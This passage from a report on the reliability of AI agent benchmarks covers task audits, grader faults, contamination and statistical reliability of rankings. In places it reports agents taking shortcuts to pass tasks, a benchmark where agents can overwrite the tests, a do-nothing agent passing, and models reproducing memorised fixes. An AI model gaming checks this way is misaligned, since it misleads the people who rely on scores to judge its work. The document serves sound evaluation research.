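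Three manual runs did not always establish the right answer. In one task, all three runs had agreed, but several agents failed it without any visible mistake. The team ran the script twice more, and the result varied. If a script gives one answer 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, three runs will agree by chance 37 percent of the time. In another task, the answer depended on whether the agent used the Python version of the original study or a current one.

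Expert curation thus failed to prevent many faults. The builders had confirmed that each answer was right for someone who followed the intended route with the intended software, but this check could not reveal the other routes an agent might take. A second set of tasks had similar problems. The team had written 30 tasks from other fields alongside the original benchmark, and after reading the logs they removed 12 and edited 8, about the same proportion as before. They then added six, bringing the total to 24. Although these tasks had already passed one audit, logs from twelve further agents revealed faults in six of them. The team removed five and regraded one, leaving a 19-task suite called CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution").

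The faults affected strong agents' scores less than one would expect from the number of faulty tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 scored 95 percent on the original suite after the December repairs and 90 percent on v1.1, a difference of two or three tasks. Grading errors had lowered its original score, and the shortcuts do not seem to have raised it much, perhaps because an agent that can run the code hardly needs them.

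### What 39 tasks can separate

Nadgir and colleagues ran each of 20 combinations of model, settings and scaffold once on v1.1. The table shows eight of them with 95 percent Wilson intervals. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding scaffold.

| Model | Scaffold | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% | 91–100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 97% | 87–99% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | Codex CLI | 95% | 83–99% |
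| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 92% | 80–97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 90% | 76–96% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | Codex CLI | 85% | 70–93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 82% | 67–91% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | CORE-Agent | 51% | 36–66% |

GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher with Codex CLI than with CORE-Agent, and the two intervals do not overlap. The task-by-task comparison is stronger evidence of a difference. Codex CLI succeeded on 17 tasks that CORE-Agent failed, and CORE-Agent succeeded on none that Codex CLI failed. Two equally good agents would produce a result that lopsided about once in 65,000 comparisons. A set of 39 tasks is more than enough to detect an effect this large.

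Scores on the 39 tasks cannot rank the leading agents. One agent solved all 39 and five others solved 38. Under the standard exact test, the leader is demonstrably better than another agent only if that agent failed at least six tasks, which means it scored 85 percent or below. Six of the other 19 agents did. The remaining 13, which scored 87 to 97 percent, could be just as good as the leader.

Nadgir and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more lenient test. It replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so 39 tasks count as about six, and it would treat a gap of up to 12 points between the first and fifth agents as a tie. The actual gap was 2.6 points, or one task. That gap is still not significant when all 39 tasks are counted, so the suite is saturated by either standard.

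The new scores also shrink the gap reported in December. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code led CORE-Agent by 36 points on the original suite but by only 8 points, or three tasks, on v1.1. CORE-Agent's score with that model rose from 42 to 82 percent. Repaired tasks, a different grader and different run settings could each have contributed. Single runs add further uncertainty. Princeton's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run for 47 of its 49 agents. On that leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored nine points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code, a difference of four tasks that could easily be luck.

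Scores also depend on the scaffold's version. With GPT-5.1, an older version of Codex CLI scored about 40 percent higher than a newer one, which stopped working on tasks much sooner. This difference is far larger than any between the leading models.

Twelve agents built on Codex CLI scored between 84 and 100 percent on the 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science. They averaged 91 percent, compared with 94 percent on v1.1. High scores therefore do not depend on the original mix of fields. With so few tasks, however, even a perfect score has a confidence interval that reaches down to 83 percent, so the test could have missed a moderate drop in some fields.

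### What the suite still measured

Nadgir and colleagues argue that a benchmark remains useful after its scores saturate, because agents with equal scores can differ in other ways. Cost is the clearest example. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60 percent less. A buyer can choose between them on cost without knowing which is slightly more accurate.

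To measure consistency, the team ran five of the Codex CLI agents five more times. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, partly because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. Five agents are too few to establish a general pattern.

After each of these runs, the team asked the agent how confident it was. The agents succeeded in 93 percent of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32 percent. Their confidence fell as they met more error messages, although the number of error messages had no relation to success. None of the agents distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. The gap between confidence and success is well supported, since it recurs across hundreds of runs. The evidence on telling right answers from wrong ones is weaker, because the agents produced few wrong answers.

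The logs also revealed that two scaffolds with equal scores had different weaknesses. Opus 4.5 solved 82 percent of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and the same share with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but on 12 tasks only one of the two succeeded. Across all the failures the team classified, CORE-Agent tended to report the wrong quantity, while OpenCode more often ran out of time or could not install the software. These types of failure are a clearer guide for developers than the disagreements on individual tasks, some of which may be random because each scaffold had only one run. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents may rewrite more often on harder tasks, but the gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

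### Twenty papers with and without an agent

When the CORE-Bench team announced the benchmark in *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), they expected better scores to lead to agents useful to scientists. Nadgir and colleagues tested this with a small randomised experiment. They chose 10 award-winning machine-learning papers and 10 social science studies, and picked one published result from each. Five co-authors, all with master's degrees in data science, then tried to reproduce these results in 50 sessions. Each person worked on five papers with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and on five others without any generative AI. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and one without.

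After adjusting for differences between papers and between people, the team estimated that manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The published standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true factor is probably higher than the estimate, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

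The experiment gives good evidence that people worked faster with the agent, but little evidence that they worked more accurately. They matched the published result, exactly or within tolerance, in 18 of 25 sessions with the agent and 15 of 25 without it. Five of the ten failures without the agent were due to the time limit. The participants had co-written the study and knew when they had the agent's help, which may have affected how they worked. Twenty papers were enough to show the gain in speed because it was large and each paper was tested both with and without the agent.

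### Whether a larger suite could have had the same audit

The small size of CORE-Bench made a complete audit practical. In December 2025, the run with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 cost $87, about $2 a task, and left only ten failures to check by hand. Running a thousand similar tasks would still be affordable, at about $1,900. But an agent with the same score would leave about 220 failures to check, and it might have taken shortcuts on any of the hundreds of tasks it passed.

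Language models can do much of this reading. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and software environment to find contradictions. Checking 50 complex biology tasks cost less than $15, and the models together identified 20 of the 24 faults that experts had separately found. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar system to more than 34,000 tasks. It found 14 of the 21 faults that one benchmark's maintainers had independently repaired.

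However, many of CORE-Bench's faults appear only in the logs, where the results are more mixed. Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan logs from several benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, and compared the models' flags with human judgements. The table counts a log as flagged if either model flagged it.

| Fault | Share of faulty logs flagged | Share of sound logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
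| Answer open to guessing | 93% | 17% |
| Broken tool or software | 78% | 17% |
| Answer available to the agent | 75% | 20% |
| Unclear answer format | 61% | 13% |

If a suite had 1,000 tasks with one log each, and 100 of the logs showed an agent using an available answer, models with these rates would flag 75 of those 100 and wrongly flag 180 of the remaining 900. People would read 255 logs instead of 1,000 but miss the other 25 in which an agent used an available answer. These rates may be optimistic, because the human graders could see the models' verdicts before giving their own.

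People still need to read the logs because the models often lack context. On CORE-Bench, the models flagged missing Python packages as broken software, although installing the packages is part of the task. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that using models as judges only replaces one unreliable grader with another. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible for detecting a copied answer, but less so for detecting a subtle scientific mistake.

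How many logs people need to read also depends on their purpose. Mohl and colleagues calculate that reviewers who would notice a given fault four times in five need to read about 75 randomly chosen logs, and find no instance of it, to show that fewer than 5 percent of a benchmark's logs contain it. That number is the same for a suite of 1,000 tasks as for one of 100,000. An auditor who wants to repair every faulty task has to check all the tasks, so the work grows with the size of the suite.

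A larger version of CORE-Bench could therefore have had a similar but less thorough audit, with models screening every log and people checking the flagged ones. Someone would still have had to rerun the code to find some faults, as with the script whose answer varied. For longer tasks, the main obstacle becomes the cost of the runs. One attempt at a PaperBench task costs about $400, so running a thousand such tasks once would cost about $400,000 in model fees alone.

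## Errors in large benchmarks and the case for breadth

Auditors could examine all 45 of CORE-Bench's tasks. When a benchmark has several hundred, they usually check only some, starting with those that look suspicious. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, shows how much the choice of tasks to check affects an audit's result. It tests software engineering rather than research, but engineers reviewed every task before its release and several teams have audited it since.

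### The 138 tasks that OpenAI rechecked

Each SWE-bench Verified task starts from a problem reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix. Tests the agent cannot see then check whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500.

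By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit meant to find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame. OpenAI selected 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4 percent:

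- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected fixes that worked. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. One original repair solved three problems in a mathematics library. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.
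- The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

The 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the whole set. That is a minimum, because the audit left out 362 of the tasks. But o3 had consistently passed the tests for those 362, so few of these tests are likely to reject correct fixes, though some could still accept wrong ones.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had reached a lower figure. They identified 85 tasks that five leading agents had all failed, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives an error rate of about 6 percent for the whole set. Extending it to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved gives about 10 percent. They settled on 5 to 10 percent, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still quotes that range, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

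Both audits concentrated on tasks that agents found hard, but reviewers judged 35 percent of the tasks (14 of 40) faulty in one audit and 59 percent in the other. The 95 percent interval for the first figure is 22 to 50 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The reviewers probably applied different standards.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If no agent can honestly solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score is 83.6 percent, or 418 of 500 tasks. The best score at the time of the audit was just below that. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, or about 470 tasks. Even if the model solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed at least 52 of the faulty ones.

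This does not prove that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a strong model may sometimes infer what a hidden test requires from a project's conventions. But memory can also help. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a new parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

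OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. Another model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce both from a task's identification code alone. These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many.

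Contamination makes narrow tests more harmful. A model that has seen the original fix may know the function name that the tests require, while an equally capable model that has not seen it fails. Because only some models have this advantage, it can reverse a ranking.

Anthropic argued that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. It had a Claude model estimate the probability that each fix came from memory, based on signs such as verbatim code and distinctive comments. This check can miss cases where the model memorised only a parameter's name and wrote the rest itself. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on the benchmark.

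### Fixes that pass the tests but would not be accepted

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, looked for the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the tasks and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which came from AI. They approved only 68 percent of the human fixes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the score from the tests.

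Many rejections concerned style or the project's standards, so the gap doesn't measure the share of wrong fixes. Unlike human developers, the agents also couldn't revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different today.

METR also had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected fix on only one task. This result isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 59 percent, because OpenAI checked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether a particular failed fix was good enough to accept. A result of 1 in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 18 percent.

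### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They started with 17 that leading AI companies use or that won conference awards, and chose ten that were open-source, popular and varied. They did not select benchmarks for apparent faults, but the sample is not random.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items in three parts. Ten items cover task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. For example, builders should keep the answers out of the agent's reach and investigate when agents fail easy tasks but solve hard ones. Another twenty items cover outcome validity, which means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. An agent should not pass by listing every possible answer, for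 instance. The last thirteen items cover reporting, such as whether the builders disclose known faults and give error bars.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting item. Daniel Kang, a member of the team, gives an example in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. One task in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, was to find how long a route would take. The grader accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes", although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

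A benchmark counts as having a problem even if only a few of its tasks are affected, so the size of the error matters more than the count:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing passes tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
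| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer use), Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated language model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures come from tricks the auditors devised, so they measure how wrong a score could be rather than the error in published scores. Even so, the do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent that solved 35 percent of the airline tasks. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures measure errors in real agents' results. The OSWorld figure is the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could lower any agent's score.

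A low error rate can still change a ranking when the leading agents have similar scores. Earlier researchers found that agents had passed with wrong fixes on only 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but stricter tests changed the leaderboard positions of 24 percent of the agents.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader looked for a pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass even if the command it included never ran. This had inflated scores by 32.5 points. Agents passed another kind of attack so consistently that the team suspected a fault and found a shortcut. Removing it lowered success rates by 10 percent.

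*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the same checks to a small suite of scientific machine-learning problems. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts, which the team removed, and a separate agent now computes every score with the benchmark's own evaluation code. The main unmet requirement was a comparison with human researchers.

### Whether large benchmarks have more faulty tasks

Auditing only failed tasks overstates the share of faulty tasks in a benchmark, and the overstatement grows as agents improve. Suppose 10 percent of tasks reject correct work, and an agent fails all of these and 20 percent of the sound tasks. Faulty tasks then make up 36 percent of its failures. If a better agent still fails every faulty task but only 5 percent of the sound ones, that share rises to 69 percent.

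Error rates from different audits are comparable only when the auditors look for the same fault and either check every task or can estimate the rate among the tasks they didn't check. The audits in the table meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Faulty among those checked | Estimate for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 that o3 often failed | 59% | At least 16% |
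| SWE-bench Verified (Brand and Denain) | 40 that five agents had all failed | 35% | 5–10% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (Zhu and colleagues) | All 46 | 28% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench (Nadgir and colleagues) | All 45 | 33% with errors, 44% with shortcuts | The same |

The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's 16 percent and the 33 percent of CORE-Bench tasks with errors, since in both cases most of the faults caused correct work to fail. CORE-Bench, the smaller suite, has the higher error rate. Its auditors may have searched harder, and a research task can be faulty in more ways than a short software repair. OpenAI has no figure to compare with the 44 percent of CORE-Bench tasks that had shortcuts, because it was not looking for tasks that are too easy to pass.

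Counts of known faults also depend on how long people have had to find them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 language model benchmarks. Those 40 were 51 months old on average, compared with 31 months for the rest.

The available audits therefore do not support the claim that large benchmarks have a higher share of faulty tasks. Small suites are still easier to audit completely, but a large benchmark can lose more tasks and still give precise scores. Removing the 82 faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified would not fix contamination, but it would leave 418 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points for an agent that solves 80 percent of them.

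### The argument from coverage

The strongest reason to prefer a broad benchmark is that it tests more of the skills that research requires. Suppose research consists of four equally important skills, and an agent succeeds on 80, 40, 30 and 5 percent of tasks in them. Its average is about 39 percent. A suite that tests only the agent's best skill will give a score near 80 percent, about 41 points too high, however many tasks it has. A suite with just five tasks for each skill has a typical error of 9 points.

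Twenty varied tasks are therefore better than a thousand narrow ones for estimating overall ability, but much worse for judging any one skill. With five tasks on a skill, a success rate of 40 percent has a standard error of 22 points.

Large benchmarks can be narrow. Brand and Denain note that nearly half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks come from Django and more than 80 percent from five projects. The benchmark's annotators judged that an experienced engineer could complete about 90 percent of the tasks in under an hour. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can design a new system, let alone an experiment.

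AstaBench was an attempt to cover research more fully. Its 2,400 problems include about 1,900 for testing, and the rest are for developing agents. Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents of 22 types in 2025. The scores are now out of date, but they illustrate how uneven an agent's abilities can be:

| Skill | Test problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising literature | 617 | 80% or more on questions, but about 43% of the required content in literature tables |
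| Writing and running code | 982 | 41% on setting up and running published experiments |
| Data analysis | 239 | 34% |
| Whole research projects | 80 | About 70% of steps, but at most 5% of projects completed |

A suite of only literature questions would have suggested that agents were nearly ready to assist with research in general. The results for whole projects also show how failures compound across steps, which shorter tasks would miss. If an agent has a 70 percent chance of completing each of ten independent steps, it completes all ten only about 3 percent of the time.

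Breadth also affects how much a new model appears to improve. With the same simple scaffold, GPT-5 scored at most 5 points higher than the older o3 on most of the eleven benchmarks, but 13 to 25 points higher on four of them. Anyone testing on a single benchmark could have concluded that the new model was a major advance or that it hardly mattered, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5 also made several of the team's specialised agents worse, which testing only the simple scaffold would not have revealed.

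### What AstaBench controls, and where it is still thin

Bragg and colleagues list five principles for comparing agents. One is that tasks should reflect what users ask for, so the team based many literature problems on real requests to its own research assistant. Another is that agents should have the same tools, because an agent with access to a better collection of papers can score higher without being more capable. AstaBench therefore supplies a search tool that returns only papers published before a fixed date, which also stops correct answers from changing as new work appears.

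Reports should include an agent's cost, since running it many times and taking a majority vote can raise its score. AstaBench calculates every agent's cost from one fixed price list. The two remaining principles are that instructions should work for any general agent and that new agents should be compared with strong, varied competitors.

These controls did not prevent a fault that many tasks shared. In October 2025, two months after the release, the team changed the instructions for its paper-search tasks because the original wording had not fairly reflected how the grader awarded points. Scores for general agents rose on one of the two search benchmarks, while on the other some rose and others fell. The team's own specialised search agent was unaffected because it had replaced that part of the instructions. The fault had therefore favoured some agents over others, and having 267 problems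 in the larger search benchmark did not prevent this. The main conclusions did not change.

Individual skills also have fewer tasks than the total suggests. The experiment-running benchmark has 45 test problems, AstaBench's version of CORE-Bench has 37, and the two whole-project benchmarks have 40 each. Sets of that size can detect GPT-5's largest gains but not a difference of 5 points. AstaBench is in effect a collection of small suites and a few larger ones. It also leaves out much of science, since six of its eleven benchmarks cover only computer science and two cover only biology.

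### What predicts saturation

Builders of small suites hope that expert-written tasks will stay useful for longer, while critics expect small suites to saturate sooner. Akhtar and colleagues tested both ideas, among others, on their 60 benchmarks. They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

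saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are clearly different. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula for the saturation index. It uses a standard error that depends on the number of tasks, although the team softened the effect by using the square root of that number instead. If the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 85 percent, the index is 0.89 with 100 tasks, which counts as highly saturated, and 0.32 with 10,000. A twelve-task suite would count as highly saturated even if the best model scored 60 percent and the fifth-best 40. Size is not the only influence, since ignoring it left the benchmarks in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.88), but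 the finding mostly reflects the fact that small samples cannot detect small differences.

The evidence on age does not depend on that formula, but it is weaker. About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the factors together. Older benchmarks may be saturated more often because developers gradually tune their models to familiar tests, or simply because models have improved.

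Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which gives some support to the case for small suites. Several, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still separated the leading models after years of use. But crowdsourced benchmarks tended to be older, and experts may write harder questions, so careful checking may not be the cause of the lower saturation.

The team found no sign that hiding the test data delays saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data, too few to rule out a substantial benefit, since a single benchmark changes their saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The index also cannot show whether hidden data prevents contamination. Leaked answers may help some models more than others, which can widen the gaps between their scores and make a benchmark look less saturated.

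## What leaderboard data show about adding tasks

A leaderboard records how different models did on the same tasks, often in more than one scaffold. Researchers can use these records to estimate how much a benchmark would gain from more tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22 agent benchmarks and found that even an unlimited number of tasks would barely improve the rankings of models, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scaffold.

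### Dividing a score into its sources

Their method is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests and set out in a 1972 book. It treats each score as an overall average plus adjustments. Some adjustments depend on one factor, such as how capable the model is, how hard the task is or how helpful the scaffold is. Others, called interactions, depend on a combination of factors, as when a model works unusually well in one scaffold.

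PaperBench's 2025 results show a large interaction between model and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0 percent with BasicAgent and 16.1 percent with IterativeAgent, while o1 scored 13.2 and 24.4 percent. The models' averages across the two scaffolds are almost equal, at 18.6 and 18.8 percent, and the scaffolds' averages across the two models differ by about 3 points. The interaction is the remaining difference of about 4 points between each score and the value predicted from these averages.

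A laboratory that will use one model in one scaffold wants to know how good that pair is, so the interaction between model and scaffold is part of what it is measuring, but the interaction is an error for someone who wants to know which model is better in general.

A scaffold that helps or hurts every model equally doesn't affect the ranking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks. All three models scored lowest in the same scaffold, one of them 27 points below its best score. Most of that drop was common to all three models.

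### Two scaffolds and unlimited tasks

For a ranking of models, Hardy and colleagues calculate

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(nk))

where n is the number of tasks, k is the number of scaffolds, and the other letters are variances:

- M is the variance between models in their average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind studied.
- T is the variance from interactions between models and tasks, as when a model is unusually good at one task.
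- S is the variance from interactions between models and scaffolds.
- R is everything left over, including random variation between runs.

Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the models' measured averages and the averages they would have over all such tasks and scaffolds. If both sets of averages follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen models will come out in the right order 75 percent of the time when reliability is 0.5 and 83 percent when it is 0.75. The formula leaves out the difficulty of the tasks and the general helpfulness of the scaffolds because they raise or lower all the models' averages together when every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds.

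Suppose M is 1, T is 1, S is 0.8 and R is 4. These numbers are invented, but they show how the terms behave.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | T/n | S/k | R/(nk) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.77 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 200 raises reliability by 0.06, and adding any number beyond that raises it by less than 0.01. The S/k term stays at 0.4 because every new task is run with the same two scaffolds. Adding two more scaffolds to the original 20 tasks raises reliability more than adding unlimited tasks, and it requires 80 runs per model, compared with 400 for 200 tasks with two scaffolds.

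In a ranking of fixed model-scaffold pairs, the interaction between model and scaffold counts as signal instead of error. Adding tasks then shrinks all the remaining error, so reliability approaches 1.

### Reliability on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs, of which 29,923 came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The rest came from 13 benchmarks in Harbor-Index. They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. The table gives their estimates for the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

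| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed pairs | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific data analysis) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
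| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web errands) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every benchmark ranked fixed pairs reliably, with values from 0.94 to 0.99. The values for ranking models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would raise them by at most 0.10.

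CORE-Bench Hard, with 45 tasks, ranked models far more reliably than Online-Mind2Web did with 300. One reason is that models' scores on CORE-Bench Hard covered the widest range of any of the nine benchmarks, and models that differ a lot are easier to rank. The order of the models was also more consistent across scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate this consistency at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was not complete even on CORE-Bench Hard, where Claude Code greatly raised the score of Opus 4.5 but not that of Opus 4.1.

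The high reliability for fixed pairs favors small suites. On CORE-Bench Hard, the same formula implies a reliability of about 0.90 with only twelve tasks, enough to order nine in ten randomly chosen pairs of agents correctly. But the agents on that leaderboard range from very weak to very strong, so most random pairs are easy to order. Reliability would be much lower among the leading agents alone.

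The results for models are a good reason not to expand a benchmark that already has hundreds of tasks. Benchmarks with 300 or more tasks had almost nothing to gain from further tasks, while τ-bench Airline, with 50, had the most to gain. But the results are a poor reason to use only a dozen tasks, because removing tasks can lower reliability more than adding them raises it. Cutting CORE-Bench Hard from 45 tasks to 12 would lower its reliability for models from 0.84 to about 0.73, twice as much as unlimited tasks would raise it. On τ-bench Airline, reliability would fall from 0.57 to about 0.39.

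### Spreading the same tasks over more benchmarks

A model can also be unusually good at one benchmark. To allow for this, Hardy and colleagues fitted a second model to all nine benchmarks together. With b benchmarks, k scaffolds and N tasks in total,

reliability = M / (M + B/b + S/k + C/(bk) + T/N + R/(Nk))

where B is the variance from interactions between models and benchmarks, and C is the variance from combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold. Only B and C are divided by the number of benchmarks. Taking the same N tasks from more benchmarks therefore reduces those two terms and leaves the others alone.

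They estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. For two randomly chosen models, the chance of the right order rises from 73 to 83 percent. The published variances make it possible to compare this with other ways of spending the effort. M is about 0.61, B 0.27, S 0.13, C 0.30, T 0.77 and R 3.29, which give the following approximate values:

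| Benchmarks | Tasks in total | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 126 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 9 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 126 | 2 | 0.82 |

Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running 14 tasks from each benchmark, or 126 in total, would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

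Across repeated random draws of 15 tasks per benchmark, the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but models still moved by four places on average, and the top model changed in about one draw in six. With five tasks per benchmark, the correlation fell to 0.79 and the top model changed in more than a third of the draws. Samples of this size can separate strong models from weak ones but are unreliable for choosing between models that rank close together.

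A pooled ranking also measures general ability as an agent, and only three of the nine benchmarks involve scientific research. Model rankings differ even among those three. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49 between CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode but only 0.18 between SciCode and ScienceAgentBench. The ranking on CORE-Bench Hard was closer to the ranking on the airline customer-service benchmark, at 0.58, than to the ranking on either of the other research benchmarks. A single research benchmark, whatever its size, is therefore weak evidence about which model is best at research in general.

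Some outside evidence suggests that the pooled analysis finds real differences between models. Hardy and colleagues compared its ranking with results on four benchmarks that they had not used to estimate it. Kendall's τ averaged 0.79, versus 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. However, each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the improvement was not clearly larger than chance on any single benchmark.

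### What the analysis takes for granted

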